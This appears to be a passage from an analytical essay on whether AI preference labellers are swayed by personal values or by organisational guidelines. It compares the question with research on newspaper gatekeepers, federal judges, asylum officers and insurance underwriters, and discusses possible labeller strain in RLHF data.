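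Many items barely raise a moral question. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,501 texts from Anthropic's 2022 preference data by the main value each one expressed. They classed 37% as seeking information and 31% as wisdom or knowledge, but only 6% as well-being and peace and 3% as justice and rights. These figures describe the conversations, not the labellers, and a request for information can still be morally charged. Even so, a labeller's views on authority or fairness probably have little to do with most of these choices. Those views would also do little to predict whether she likes long answers or bullet points, although such tastes seem to be behind much of the disagreement in preference data. If a moral questionnaire fails to predict her labels, that is therefore evidence against the influence of her values, but her tastes may still affect how she labels.

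Commercial projects narrow the differences between people further. If screening leaves a pool of labellers with similar views, those views predict less about the labels. Detailed guidelines also leave less disagreement for background to explain, as Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech suggests. Ali and colleagues' short definitions, like the one in that experiment, probably restrained personal opinion far less than detailed guidelines would.

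Obi and colleagues' own labelling is another example of high agreement under shared rules. Five researchers, from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, discussed a common codebook and practised with it, then independently classified 200 texts with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. That is about twice the agreement within any of Ali and colleagues' groups, even though the members of each group shared a gender, an ethnicity or a political outlook. The comparison is rough, because naming the value in a text is a different task from rating its toxicity, and five colleagues on one project may think alike for other reasons.

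On the car-keys question, a labeller's regard for old people's independence might predict her choice well if the company had no rule about family decisions, and hardly at all if it had a clear one. The company could check this by asking its labellers about their values and marking which items a rule clearly covers. If the labellers' answers predicted their choices equally well whether or not a rule clearly covered the item, the guidelines would be affecting the labels less than the company thinks.

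## What newsroom studies found about personal judgment and routine

Since 1950, researchers have argued about whether news choices come from the journalist or the organisation. Much of the evidence concerns wire editors, who decide which news agency stories a paper will print. Like labellers, they judge material that others supply and work for an employer with its own idea of a good choice.

### Mr. Gates and his reasons

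The dispute began with *The "Gatekeeper"* (White, 1950), a study of one wire editor at a morning newspaper in a Midwestern city of about 100,000 people. For a week in February 1949, the editor, whom White called Mr. Gates, kept everything he received from three news agencies. He printed 1,297 of the roughly 12,000 column inches he received. After finishing work at one each morning, he went through the rejected stories and wrote on each why he had turned it down, if he could remember.

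Some of the editor's notes are plainly personal. He rejected one story because "He's too Red" and another because he didn't care for suicides, and he never used anything about the Townsend Plan, a pension proposal. In a later questionnaire he admitted that he disliked President Truman's economics and the Catholic Church. White concluded that news selection is highly subjective.

By White's own count, however, 640 (48%) of the 1,333 reasons Mr. Gates gave for rejecting stories were about lack of space, and another 172 (13%) were that he was waiting for a later version or further developments. Most of the rest were judgments about quality or interest, such as "dull writing". Flat refusals such as "never use this" and "propaganda" made up only about 4%.

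"No space" is a weak explanation, though, because Mr. Gates ran out of space by giving it to stories he preferred. He could also give different reasons for the same decision. One evening all three agencies sent a statement in which an American cardinal complained about their coverage of the trial of Cardinal Mindszenty in Hungary. Mr. Gates rejected all three versions. He called the first propaganda, wrote "No space—pure propaganda" on the second, and on the third wrote only that he would pass. Counting his stated reasons therefore can't settle how personal his choices were.

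The Mindszenty trial was a test of Mr. Gates's prejudice. He had said he didn't help the Church much, yet on 9 February he gave Mindszenty about half of the 44 inches he devoted to human interest stories. The news agencies were sending a great deal about the trial, and newspapers across the country were featuring it prominently.

His account of his own tastes doesn't fit his choices well either. He said he went for human interest stories "in a big way". They filled 23% of his space, more than any other category, but they made up 35% of what the agencies sent. He used only 7% of the human interest copy he received, the lowest rate of any category, compared with 31% of the science copy. Duplication explains some of the low rate, since an editor who loves a story will still print only one of three agencies' versions.

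In 1977 the sociologist Paul Hirsch reread the study and drew attention to the news the agencies had supplied. Whitney and Becker (1982) recount in *'Keeping the Gates' for Gatekeepers* that Hirsch and two other researchers, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, found it remarkable how closely Mr. Gates's selection matched the agencies' own. McCombs and Shaw ranked categories of news by how much the agencies sent and by how much he used. The two rankings correlated at 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was 0.80 for a study of the same editor 17 years later.

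The size of such a correlation depends on how finely the news is divided. Whitney and Becker attribute the 0.64 to seven categories, but White's table yields that figure with his original 13 categories, and about 0.93 when they are combined into seven broad ones. The correlation also does not measure which stories an editor chose within a category. An editor could give politics the same share as the agencies did and print only stories favourable to his own party.

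### How newspapers taught a policy that nobody stated

In *Social Control in the Newsroom*, Breed (1955) asked how a publisher gets staff to follow a policy that many of them dislike. He defined policy as a paper's consistent leaning on certain subjects, expressed by omitting, burying or featuring stories. He interviewed about 120 newsmen at medium-sized papers, mostly in the north-eastern United States. Of 72 reporters and other junior staff, 42 held more liberal views than their publisher's policy and only three held more conservative ones. Staff usually followed the policy even when they disagreed with it.

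In interview after interview, reporters said nobody had ever told them what their paper's policy was. They said they had learned it "by osmosis", which meant reading their own paper, noticing what editors cut, gossiping about the bosses and taking hints. One reporter wrote a series about hotels that discriminated against Jews. His boss didn't like it, the series never appeared, and the reporter began to understand the policy. Another gave less coverage to a coming strike after a remark from his boss.

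Breed gave six reasons why staff conformed:

- They feared punishment, although one editor had fired only two men in 12 years.
- They felt grateful to senior colleagues and respected them.
- They wanted promotion, or a good reputation to take elsewhere.
- No rival group claimed their loyalty, since their union left policy alone.
- They enjoyed the work and the company.
- They cared most about getting the news, which left little energy for fighting over slant.

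Only the second, staff's respect for their seniors, varied much between newspapers. At the few where staff lacked this respect, they were apathetic about policy and sometimes hostile to it.

Breed also described how reporters got around policy. Policy was often vague, and an editor who hadn't been at an event couldn't know what the reporter had left out. Reporters with a regular territory, such as the police station, had the most freedom, and some suppressed stories that would have served a policy they disliked. Well-known writers could depart from policy more than beginners could. Personal views therefore had most influence where the policy was unclear or nobody could check, and one would expect the same of labellers' views.

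Breed's evidence is what newsmen said about themselves, and he did not choose his sample at random. He did not compare their copy with what they would have written elsewhere. His figures also don't show whether newsrooms overrode people's views or changed them. He found that 34 of the 46 staff under 35 were more liberal than the policy, but only eight of the 26 older staff were. Breed thought the older men had "mellowed". The most liberal ones may instead have left journalism, or that generation may always have been more conservative. If they did mellow, a veteran who followed the policy was also following his own values, so policy and personal values could both explain his choices.

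Outward compliance could also be deceptive. *The Roots of a Sociology of News* (Reese and Ballinger, 2001) collects Breed's memories of his years as a reporter on the *Oakland Post-Enquirer*. The paper's owner, Hearst, wanted reverent coverage of patriotic events. Reporters supplied it, so a count of their stories would have shown full compliance, but they quietly mocked the reverence by exaggerating it, writing that speakers "proclaimed" things instead of saying them.

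### Sixteen editors and one agency

Gieber (1956), in *Across the Desk*, interviewed and observed the wire editors of 16 afternoon papers in Wisconsin that took their national and foreign news only from the Associated Press (AP). He also compared what the AP sent with what the papers printed. The papers used 51% of the AP's items overall, ranging from 37% to 69% at individual papers, and their mix of subjects was representative of the AP's. At ten papers the printing department controlled the flow of copy, and most of the editors said they had no time to read stories carefully. The editors voiced many opinions about the news, but Gieber found that these generally had no effect on what they selected.

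These editors had less room for personal taste than Mr. Gates, who had three agencies to choose from and could print only about a tenth of what they sent. They all relied on the "budget", the AP's daily list of main stories, but they still disagreed about the rest, and some treated stories as news that others thought trivial. One editor favoured stories about railways, and another favoured stories about accidents.

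The employer's politics had a clearer effect on the news than the editor's own politics did. At one strongly Republican paper, policy led the editor to reject stories about Democrats. Editors at six others gave news about Republicans more prominent treatment, which Gieber confirmed from the printed pages. Most of these effects were on how prominently a story appeared rather than on whether it appeared.

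*The Gate Keeper* (Dimmick, 1974) describes research that had widened from the bias of individual editors to the organisations they worked in. But a study with one wire editor at each paper can't separate an editor's bias from the paper's influence. If the railway enthusiast had moved to another paper, he might have taken his taste with him, or his successor might have picked it up from the paper's habits. Separating the two influences requires several editors from each paper, all choosing from the same stories.

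Whitney and Becker review two further studies, one comparing categories of news and the other individual stories. At 24 Iowa dailies that relied on a single AP feed, the papers' ranking of 13 categories of news closely matched the agency's, with a coefficient of 0.915 out of 1. At six small Michigan dailies, only eight of 764 agency stories appeared in all six, and overall agreement was 31%. Both results can hold for the same papers, because two editors may each give a fifth of their space to politics and choose almost entirely different political stories.

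### An experiment with two files of stories

Whitney and Becker tested whether the mix of stories from news agencies influences editors' choices by varying that mix. In 1979 they gave 46 editors at newspapers and television stations in Columbus and Dayton, Ohio, two files, each containing the opening paragraphs of 98 stories, and asked them to pick 21 stories from each. One file had 14 stories in each of seven categories. The other roughly followed the mix that Mr. Gates had received, with 24 international stories and only five about labour. A panel had rated every story beforehand so that each category would be about equally newsworthy in both files.

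| Category | Share of balanced file | Share of editors' choices | Share of unbalanced file | Share of editors' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 14.3% | 11.0% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| Accidents and disasters | 14.3% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| Crime and vice | 14.3% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.5% |
| Human interest | 14.3% | 11.7% | 14.3% | 17.9% |
| National | 14.3% | 22.2% | 16.3% | 19.8% |
| Political | 14.3% | 9.7% | 21.4% | 21.7% |
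| International | 14.3% | 8.7% | 24.5% | 13.4% |

In the unbalanced file, the editors' choices followed the supply (a correlation of 0.71). When the supply was even, their choices did not reproduce the agencies' usual mix (a correlation of −0.41). Whitney and Becker concluded that editors don't share the agencies' news values and accept the proportions they are given more or less uncritically.

The second conclusion doesn't follow, because an editor who picked stories at random would also match the proportions in the file. If the editors had the same preferences in both files and ignored the mix, one could predict their choices from the unbalanced file by multiplying the rate at which they picked each category in the balanced file by the number of stories on offer. This prediction correlates with their actual choices at about 0.72, which is as well as the mix itself does. The mix clearly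 affected what the editors chose, but the experiment doesn't show that they used it as a cue.

The editors disagreed widely on single stories. In the balanced file, only seven of the 98 stories were chosen by at least half of the 46 editors, although 38 editors chose the most popular story. In the unbalanced file the number was 24. Since several editors came from the same newsroom, Whitney and Becker could have separated the organisation's influence from the individual's by checking whether colleagues agreed more often than editors from different newsrooms. They report differences between newspapers and television stations but no such comparison.

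### Fifty bills before Congress

*Individual and Routine Forces in Gatekeeping* (2001), by Shoemaker, Eichholz and colleagues, tests the two explanations against each other most directly. The researchers examined newspaper stories about 50 bills in the US Congress and surveyed the stories' writers and a set of editors. The writers reported personal characteristics, including education, political ideology, work experience, ethnicity, gender and how they voted. The editors rated how newsworthy each bill was, and the researchers pooled these ratings. The researchers treated newsworthiness as a routine because journalists learn shared criteria for it and apply them regardless of who is on duty.

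Bills that editors rated as more newsworthy, based on their pooled ratings, received more coverage. None of the writers' characteristics was related to the amount of coverage. These results supported Shoemaker and colleagues' prediction that newsworthiness would matter more than the journalists' own traits.

Pooling the editors' ratings gave the routine explanation an advantage, because averaging over many editors removes individual quirks and errors and measures their shared judgment accurately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that shared newsworthiness correlates with coverage at 0.5 and accounts for 40% of the variance in a single editor's ratings. One editor's ratings would then correlate with coverage at about 0.32, and the average of 20 editors' ratings at about 0.48. The measures of the writers gained no similar accuracy. Traits such as gender and education are also poor measures of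 a person's judgment of a particular bill, as they are of a labeller's judgment of a particular response. A fairer test would compare each writer's own rating of a bill with her editor's rating.

It is also unclear whether the pooled rating measures a routine. If editors at many papers agree that a tax bill matters more than a bill to rename a post office, they may be applying professional criteria or just noticing which bill affects more people. In the terms used earlier for preference scores, agreement across organisations is attributed to the item, so it isn't evidence that any one organisation shaped the choice.

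Measuring the amount of coverage could also miss personal influence. Two reporters with opposite politics could each write 800 words on a gun bill, one opening with a victim's mother and the other with a hunter. If liberals and conservatives each write more about the bills they favour, even effects on length could cancel out, as differences in values can in labellers' average ratings.

White's own experience suggests how such an influence could work. In the summer of 1947 he edited the opinion page of another paper in Peoria, Illinois, which ran the columns of Westbrook Pegler, a fierce conservative. According to Reese and Ballinger, the managing editor noticed that the columns had been getting shorter. White, a liberal, had been cutting sentences and whole paragraphs, and wasn't sure how deliberate the cuts were. He defended himself by saying that Pegler's language would offend readers.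 The paper still ran the column, so a study of which columns it ran would have missed the cuts.

### Journalists' politics and the stories they choose

Patterson and Donsbach came to a different conclusion in *News Decisions: Journalists as Partisan Actors* (1996). They surveyed journalists in five Western democracies about how they would handle hypothetical stories. Journalists' political views were modestly related to their decisions, and the relation was strongest in news systems with openly partisan papers.

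That pattern is hard to assign to either side. A conservative journalist in such a system is likely to work for a conservative paper, and her answers may reflect her own politics, her employer's, or both. The journalists also answered without a deadline or an editor to correct them. The survey is therefore a good way to find personal leanings, but it doesn't reliably show how many of them reach print.

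*There Is No Liberal Media Bias in Which News Stories Political Journalists Choose to Cover* (Hassell, Holbein and Miles, 2020) describes an experiment with working journalists in the United States. The researchers emailed thousands of them about a candidate for office and randomly varied the candidate's described ideology. Journalists were about equally interested in covering the candidate whichever description they received, even though most of those who stated their politics leaned to the left. Because the descriptions were random, differences between newspapers can't explain the result. It is strong evidence that journalists' politics have little effect on this early choice of what to cover.

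The two findings are compatible because Hassell and colleagues tested whether a journalist would take up a story, not what she would do with it afterwards. A liberal reporter might agree to interview a conservative candidate and then ask him harder questions. Gieber found a similar pattern among editors. The influence he could document was mainly on how stories were displayed, although it came from the paper's politics.

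In surveys from other countries, journalists mostly report the influence of their employer. In Okigbo's *Gatekeeping in the Nigerian Press*, twenty-one senior reporters and editors at four Nigerian newspapers said that company policy affected their selection of news, and they played down their own preferences. Journalists have a professional reason to give such answers, because their job requires neutrality. Mr. Gates also said that he had few prejudices, but he then listed several.

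### Five levels of influence

Pamela Shoemaker and Stephen Reese arranged these influences in a scheme they call the hierarchy of influences, in their textbook *Mediating the Message*. It has five levels:

1. Individuals, with their own background, politics and view of their role.
2. Routines, the repeated practices of the work, such as deadlines and criteria for newsworthiness.
3. The media organisation, with its owners, policy and internal structure.
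4. Social institutions outside it, such as advertisers, governments and sources.
5. The social system, including the ideology that most people in a society take for granted.

Mr. Gates's dislike of suicide stories belongs to the first level, and his lack of space late in the evening belongs to the second. Breed's publishers acted at the third. The distinction between the second and third levels is useful because a practice can shape everyone's choices without serving any one employer's policy, as deadlines do at Republican and Democratic papers alike.

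Organisations in the same town can differ in their routines. *Routinizing the acquisition of raw materials* (Becker, Edwards and colleagues, 2001) reports two days of observation at a newspaper and two television stations in one community. The newspaper assigned reporters to regular territories and the stations didn't. One station's methods gave a fuller picture of local events than the other's, but the two stations resembled each other more than either resembled the newspaper. Reporters in the three newsrooms therefore started from different material before anyone used personal judgment.

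The hierarchy sorts causes but doesn't predict which will be strongest. Applied to labelling, it would put a labeller's view of old people's independence at the first level, a form with no tie option at the second, the developer's guidelines at the third, competition between developers at the fourth, and a society's shared assumptions about families at the fifth. Labellers from one country who all think that children should look after their parents would agree about the car keys for a reason that neither their employer nor their individual differences could explain.

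### What editors and labellers have in common

Supply also limits labellers, who can express only the preferences that the two responses allow, just as Gieber's editors could print only what the AP sent.

Labellers at two vendors can prefer the more cautious response equally often and still disagree on many individual items. If the labellers at each vendor prefer it 60% of the time and their choices are otherwise unrelated, a labeller from one vendor and a labeller from the other would agree on only 52% of items. To find out whether the vendors apply the same standard, a developer would have to give both the same items and compare their choices.

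Other parts of the newsroom evidence apply poorly to preference labelling. Half of Mr. Gates's reasons concerned space, and whether he printed a story depended on what else had arrived that night. Preference labellers usually judge each item separately, with no page to fill and no mix of stories to imitate, so the effect that Whitney and Becker looked for has no obvious counterpart.

Breed's account depends even more on the setting. His newsmen spent years in one room with colleagues they liked and bosses they hoped to impress, and they read the paper every day. A labeller who works from home on a six-week contract may never meet the people who wrote her guidelines or see the model her labels helped to train. Of Breed's six reasons, fear of punishment probably applies more to her than it did to a reporter, since vendors remove people who fail their tests, and the other five apply much less.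 Labelling projects also tend to write down their standards, while the newspapers in Breed's survey never wrote down their policy.

The difference should matter most in cases the guidelines don't cover. A reporter with ten years on a paper can guess what the editors would want in a case nobody has discussed. A labeller who joined last week has little idea whether the developer would want its chatbot to tell a woman to take away her father's keys, so she has to rely on her own opinion or choose a response without having much of one. Newsroom studies therefore probably overstate how much short-term, remote labellers will come to agree on such cases. They are a better guide to workplaces such as the Buenos Aires office that Miceli and colleagues visited.

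Time in the job may make the difference. Hsu (2010), in *Factors affecting tv editing and responsive strategy*, surveyed 127 editors at Taiwanese television news channels and found that younger and more junior ones were more easily swayed by personal liking when they arranged the news. Senior editors may have absorbed their employers' standards, or they may be less willing to admit to favourites. A developer could look for the same pattern by testing labellers in their first week, and again a year later, on similar items that no guideline covers. If labellers absorb an unwritten standard from corrections and from each other, those who stay should agree more closely the second time. The developer would have to compare the same people both times, because agreement could also rise if those who never fitted in had left.

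## What courts, insurers and labelling vendors show about organisations and judgment

Most newsroom studies looked at one wire editor per paper, so they could not separate the editor's taste from the paper's habits. Courts and government offices allow a better test because several trained people in the same workplace apply the same written rules, and clerks often assign the cases at random. When they do, if one judge gives longer sentences on average than a colleague, the difference must come from the judges or from chance.

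### Federal judges before and after binding guidelines

Until the late 1980s, US federal judges could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum. In an experiment published in 1974, 50 judges in and around New York read identical case files. For one case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose three years. A later reanalysis attributed much of the variation to the judges' different assumptions about how long a prisoner would serve before parole. Judges who wanted the same punishment could therefore choose different sentences, much as two labellers can disagree because they interpret "helpful" differently.

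Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, and binding guidelines took effect in November 1987. Judges used the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's criminal record to find a sentencing range in a table of 258 boxes. The top of each range was at most 25% above the bottom, such as 40 to 50 months. Judges could go outside the range only for limited reasons, but by the mid-1990s they did so in about 30% of cases, most often because the defendant had helped prosecutors.

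In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (1999), Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges before and after this change, using 77,201 cases from 26 court offices between 1981 and 1993. They kept only offices that appeared to assign cases at random. To check, they interviewed court clerks and tested whether the judges in each office received similar mixes of drug, fraud, violent and other crimes.

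In 1986–87, the average sentences of two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In 1988–93, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months. The difference shrank proportionally less in months because sentences became longer overall. Among the same judges followed across both periods, the difference fell from 17–18% to between 8% and 13%.

These figures correct for chance differences in judges' caseloads. A simple comparison of judges' averages in 1986–87 gives a difference of about 31%, but identical judges would have appeared to differ by about 24% because some would have happened to receive more serious cases. A developer that ranks labellers by how often they pick the cautious response would need a similar correction, especially for labellers who have judged few items.

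Unlike the comparison between colleagues, the comparison over time is not close to an experiment. Only about half of the cases filed in 1988–89 fell under the guidelines, yet most of the drop had happened by then. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the mandatory minimum sentences Congress passed for drug crimes in 1986 contributed substantially. Mandatory minimums are also binding rules, so the study is still fairly good evidence that rules reduce personal differences, but it is weaker evidence about these particular guidelines.

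Before the guidelines, judges' severity was also quite stable, correlating at 0.70 to 0.75 from one two-year period to the next, so the differences between judges were not just a matter of mood. The later correlations are too imprecise to show whether their stability changed.

A judge's average doesn't show which crimes she treats harshly. One judge may be severe on drugs and lenient on fraud, and her colleague the reverse, yet their averages could match. Differences like these matter most in preference labels, because general harshness cancels out when a labeller compares two responses. The study therefore shows that rules can narrow differences in general harshness, which preference labels hardly contain.

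Other measurements of the same reform are less informative. In 1991, the US Sentencing Commission, which wrote the guidelines, reported that they had reduced disparity. But it had grouped cases by the factors relevant under the guidelines, so any sentence that followed the guidelines counted as consistent. A vendor that measures quality by agreement with its own test answers has the same problem. Anderson and colleagues also cite an early version of Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparity*, in which differences between judges accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.08% in 1994–95. Both shares are small because crimes vary so much, but an average gap of several months between judges can still matter to a defendant.

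The Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, which let researchers study what happens when a binding rule is loosened. The United States Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covers judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. Research on this period generally suggests that judges differed more than before the ruling. In three out of four federal district courts, judges in the same courthouse gave significantly different median sentences. If the differences did widen, the binding guidelines had probably held back judges' own views without changing them. Labellers might likewise return to their own preferences soon after a developer drops a rule.

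### Asylum officers who apply the same law

Asylum officers in the United States decide whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution and is telling the truth. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) uses government data on decisions from all eight regional asylum offices between 1999 and 2005. Clerks assigned applications to officers at random within each office, but applicants were not randomly assigned to offices.

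The offices had much in common with a well-run labelling project. New officers took a five-week course with tests, every office held four hours of training a week, and a supervisor reviewed every decision. Each month, headquarters staff and the offices discussed common problems.

The table covers applicants from countries whose nationals often win asylum. The last column gives the share of officers whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their office's average. In an office that grants 26% of applications, these are the officers who grant less than 13% or more than 39%.

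| Office | Applications granted | Officers far from their office's average |
|---|---|---|
| D | 62% | 2% |
| C | 56% | 9% |
| F | 52% | 22% |
| B | 39% | 11% |
| G | 38% | 35% |
| A | 35% | 6% |
| E | 26% | 18% |
| H | 26% | 51% |

This measure makes offices with high grant rates look more consistent. At 62%, an officer has to grant fewer than 31% or more than 93% of applications to count as far from the average. But offices E and H both granted 26%, and H had almost three times as many officers far from the average. Chance explains little of this, because every officer in the table had decided at least 50 cases. If all the officers in an office with a 26% grant rate had applied the same standard to 50 cases each, only about 4% of them would have landed that far away. (The table covers 527 officers, although the article's text refers to 884 with at least 50 cases.)

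Differences between officers were sometimes extreme. In office H, which granted 15% of Chinese applications, one officer granted 68% and another refused all 273 they decided. Chance can't explain those 273 refusals. The researchers also counted 60% of the officers there as far from the average, but this figure is less reliable because it includes officers with as few as 25 Chinese cases. With so few cases, about a quarter of officers would land far from a 15% average by chance alone.

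Grant rates also differed between offices. Office C granted 72% of Chinese applications, nearly five times the rate in office H. Chinese applicants in the two regions may have had different claims, or false claims may have been more common in one. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues doubt that this explains so large a gap, and note that grant rates for Armenian applicants, who come from a much smaller country, also varied, at 57%, 37% and 23% in three offices. Their doubt is reasonable, but comparing offices still doesn't separate the effects of applicants, officers and management. More recently, in 2020, the New York office granted asylum to 11% of Venezuelan applicants, compared with 30% nationally, according to Human Rights First's *USCIS Records Reveal Systemic Disparities in Asylum Decisions*.

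An office could also be consistent on most kinds of case but divided on one. Only about one in 11 officers at office C was far from the average overall, but 15 of 39 were on Indian applications, where grant rates ranged from 3% to 88%. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues suggest that the officers disagreed about how much persecution, or how much fraud, there was in India. A vendor's overall agreement rate could hide a similar division. Its labellers might agree on coding and cooking but disagree sharply over whether a daughter should take her father's car keys.

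All eight offices had the same law and the same training and review procedures, so these alone don't guarantee that colleagues will agree. Local supervisors may have used the procedures differently, or offices may have hired different kinds of people, and the study doesn't show which. It also leaves the cause unclear for the immigration judges who hear cases that asylum officers don't approve. Their grant rates varied with their gender and previous work, but a judge who used to work for the immigration service may have learned its outlook there or joined because she already shared it.

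### Underwriters who price the same policy

Daniel Kahneman and Olivier Sibony measure disagreement inside companies with a "noise audit", in which many employees independently judge the same case. Random assignment is unnecessary because everybody sees the same material. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman describes an audit at an insurance company. The company made up realistic, routine cases, such as insuring a financial firm against fraud, and about 50 specialists priced each one.

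Collins, who writes a blog on behavioural science, explains the usual measure:

relative difference = gap between two judgments / average of the two judgments

*How noisy is your company*, published by strategy+business, reports a median relative difference of 55% between the amounts that an insurance company's underwriters asked for. For example, if one underwriter asks for $7,250 and another $12,750, the $5,500 gap is 55% of their $10,000 average. For claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, the median was 43%. When the researchers asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%.

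The audit compares individuals within a single company. It shows that specialists with the same employer aren't interchangeable, but not how much employers differ. A single round of pricing also can't be used to distinguish underwriters who always quote high prices from those who would quote a different price next week.

Preference labels may vary less than insurance premiums. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony says that people agree more when they compare two things than when they rate each on a scale, because they may use the scale differently. An underwriter picks a dollar figure from a very wide range, while a labeller often picks only A or B. Sibony also warns that companies hide their disagreement when colleagues hear the boss's opinion before giving theirs. A labelling project that settles hard cases in a chat room would have to collect independent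 answers first to learn how much its labellers differ.

The article *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, describes a customer of a financial firm who accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices. The offices were supposed to follow the same guidelines but returned very different quotes, and the customer went to a competitor. One application isn't enough to tell whether the offices differed or only the two employees who handled it. The firm could have found out by having several employees in each office judge each of several hundred applications.

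### Labeller pools that judged the same items

Developers could run this test deliberately by sending the same comparisons to two vendors. The studies of labeller pools described earlier are similar, but they mostly vary whom a project recruits. Agreement between pools in Wong and colleagues' three cities depended heavily on the emotion. Chance could explain much of the gap between Jha's crowdworkers and experts. InstructGPT's held-out labellers came from the same vendors as the original team.

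Unlike these results, Röttger and colleagues' experiment on hate speech estimates the effect of a vendor's guidelines, because they randomly assigned similar people to different instructions. But it measured how closely people agreed within each group, not how much two vendors' labels would differ if each had its own detailed guidelines.

The comparisons suggest that recruitment can matter a lot for some questions and hardly at all for others, and that a difference between two vendors would be hard to interpret without more information. If vendor X's labellers preferred the response that leaves the car keys to the family and vendor Y's preferred the one that takes them away, the cause might be a rule about personal decisions, or X might recruit in a country where people defer more to their parents. Trying both sets of guidelines at each vendor, as proposed earlier, would separate the effect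 of the rule from the effects of hiring, training and working conditions.

### How labellers at one vendor could drift together

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that stress at work could shift many labellers' preferences together. Labellers at one vendor might change at the same time because they share schedules, tools, policies and upsetting material. The researchers offer a plan for testing this but have no evidence yet that it happens.

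They describe two ways it could start. A labeller who has spent weeks classifying violent content for safety training may still be strained when the vendor moves her to comparing responses. Or the comparisons themselves may be distressing, if users write about abuse or self-harm. In either case, they expect strained labellers to favour responses that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional reassurance and are slow to reach practical advice. A strained labeller might choose whichever car-keys response opens by telling the daughter how painful this must be, whatever it recommends.

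If strain carries over from other work, preferences should shift after a vendor moves labellers between tasks, and only among those it moved. If the comparisons cause the strain, preferences should drift within a working session as distressing prompts accumulate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also expect labellers' preferences to shift at the same time around events such as a rubric change, a new policy or a sudden increase in sensitive material. They would treat stable labels as evidence against their hypothesis if researchers had controlled for topic, model version and rubric changes.

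A jump on the day a new rubric takes effect is weak evidence of strain, because labellers may just be following the new rubric. If they are, the change should appear mainly on items the new rule covers, and should be similar for rested and tired labellers. Strain should have a more gradual effect, strongest on emotional prompts. A researcher could best tell the two apart when a vendor changes labellers' tasks but not the rubric.

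Even a small shift could affect a model. Suppose, in the paper's illustration, that 20% of labels come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the sympathetic response. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, and the gap between the two reward scores becomes about 0.12. Training can enlarge this, because it makes high-scoring responses more likely:

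change in odds = exp(score gap / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With an invented λ of 0.1, the odds of the sympathetic response would rise by a factor of about 3.3. The formula assumes perfect optimisation and an exact fit to the labels, so the real effect could be much smaller.

More labellers would not remove the shift if it points the same way in all of them. Shared conditions also make a large pool less informative than it looks. For equal groups of colleagues who each give one label, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use a standard formula from survey research:

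effective number of labellers = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

N is the total number of labellers, n is the number in each group, and ρ is how strongly answers correlate within a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and a ρ of 0.1, the pool provides as much information as about 48 independent labellers. With a ρ of 0.2, the figure is about 25. Nobody has measured ρ for preference labellers. The formula applies whatever causes the correlation, so shared guidelines or similar hiring would reduce the effective number just as shared strain would.

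The evidence that data workers are under strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and public reports don't show how many of those people also compare responses. The planned pilot study won't fill this gap. It would measure sympathetic language in three successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model trained with preference ratings from GPT-4o. The pilot can test whether the measures work, but the researchers say it can't show where the language came from. A developer could also have deliberately trained a chatbot to be warm. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need records of what individual labellers had been working on, or an experiment that varied their work.

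### What public datasets leave out

A typical public preference dataset contains the prompt, the two responses and which one was preferred. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets often include timestamps and sometimes labeller codes, but usually omit workload, breaks, earlier tasks and how items were assigned to labellers. Public datasets also rarely record which vendor supplied a label or which version of the guidelines the labeller used.

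Each omission rules out a different comparison. Without labeller codes, a researcher can't tell whether the same people are always in the minority. Without the vendor's name, she can't tell agreement among colleagues from agreement among strangers. If the dates or guideline versions are missing, a labeller who correctly applied a new rule looks as if she changed her mind. This misreading could be common where guidelines change as often as those reportedly used for Apple's AI.

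Privacy is a reason to leave out names, but codes can still show which decisions the same person made. The asylum agency gave each officer a number and each office a letter. The federal courts' public files don't show which judge heard a case, so the courts' administrative office prepared a special file for Anderson and colleagues, with a code that grouped cases by judge without identifying the judge. Developers could use similar codes for labellers, vendors and versions of the guidelines, although they may also have commercial reasons to keep such details private.

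Even with codes, the comparison would be unfair if a developer sent its hardest items to its best vendor, because that vendor's labellers might disagree more than others over harder items. Researchers could check for this as Anderson and colleagues did for the courts, by testing whether each vendor received the same mix of topics. If the mixes differ, they would have to compare vendors only on items that both had judged, and a developer that pays for each item once will have no such items.
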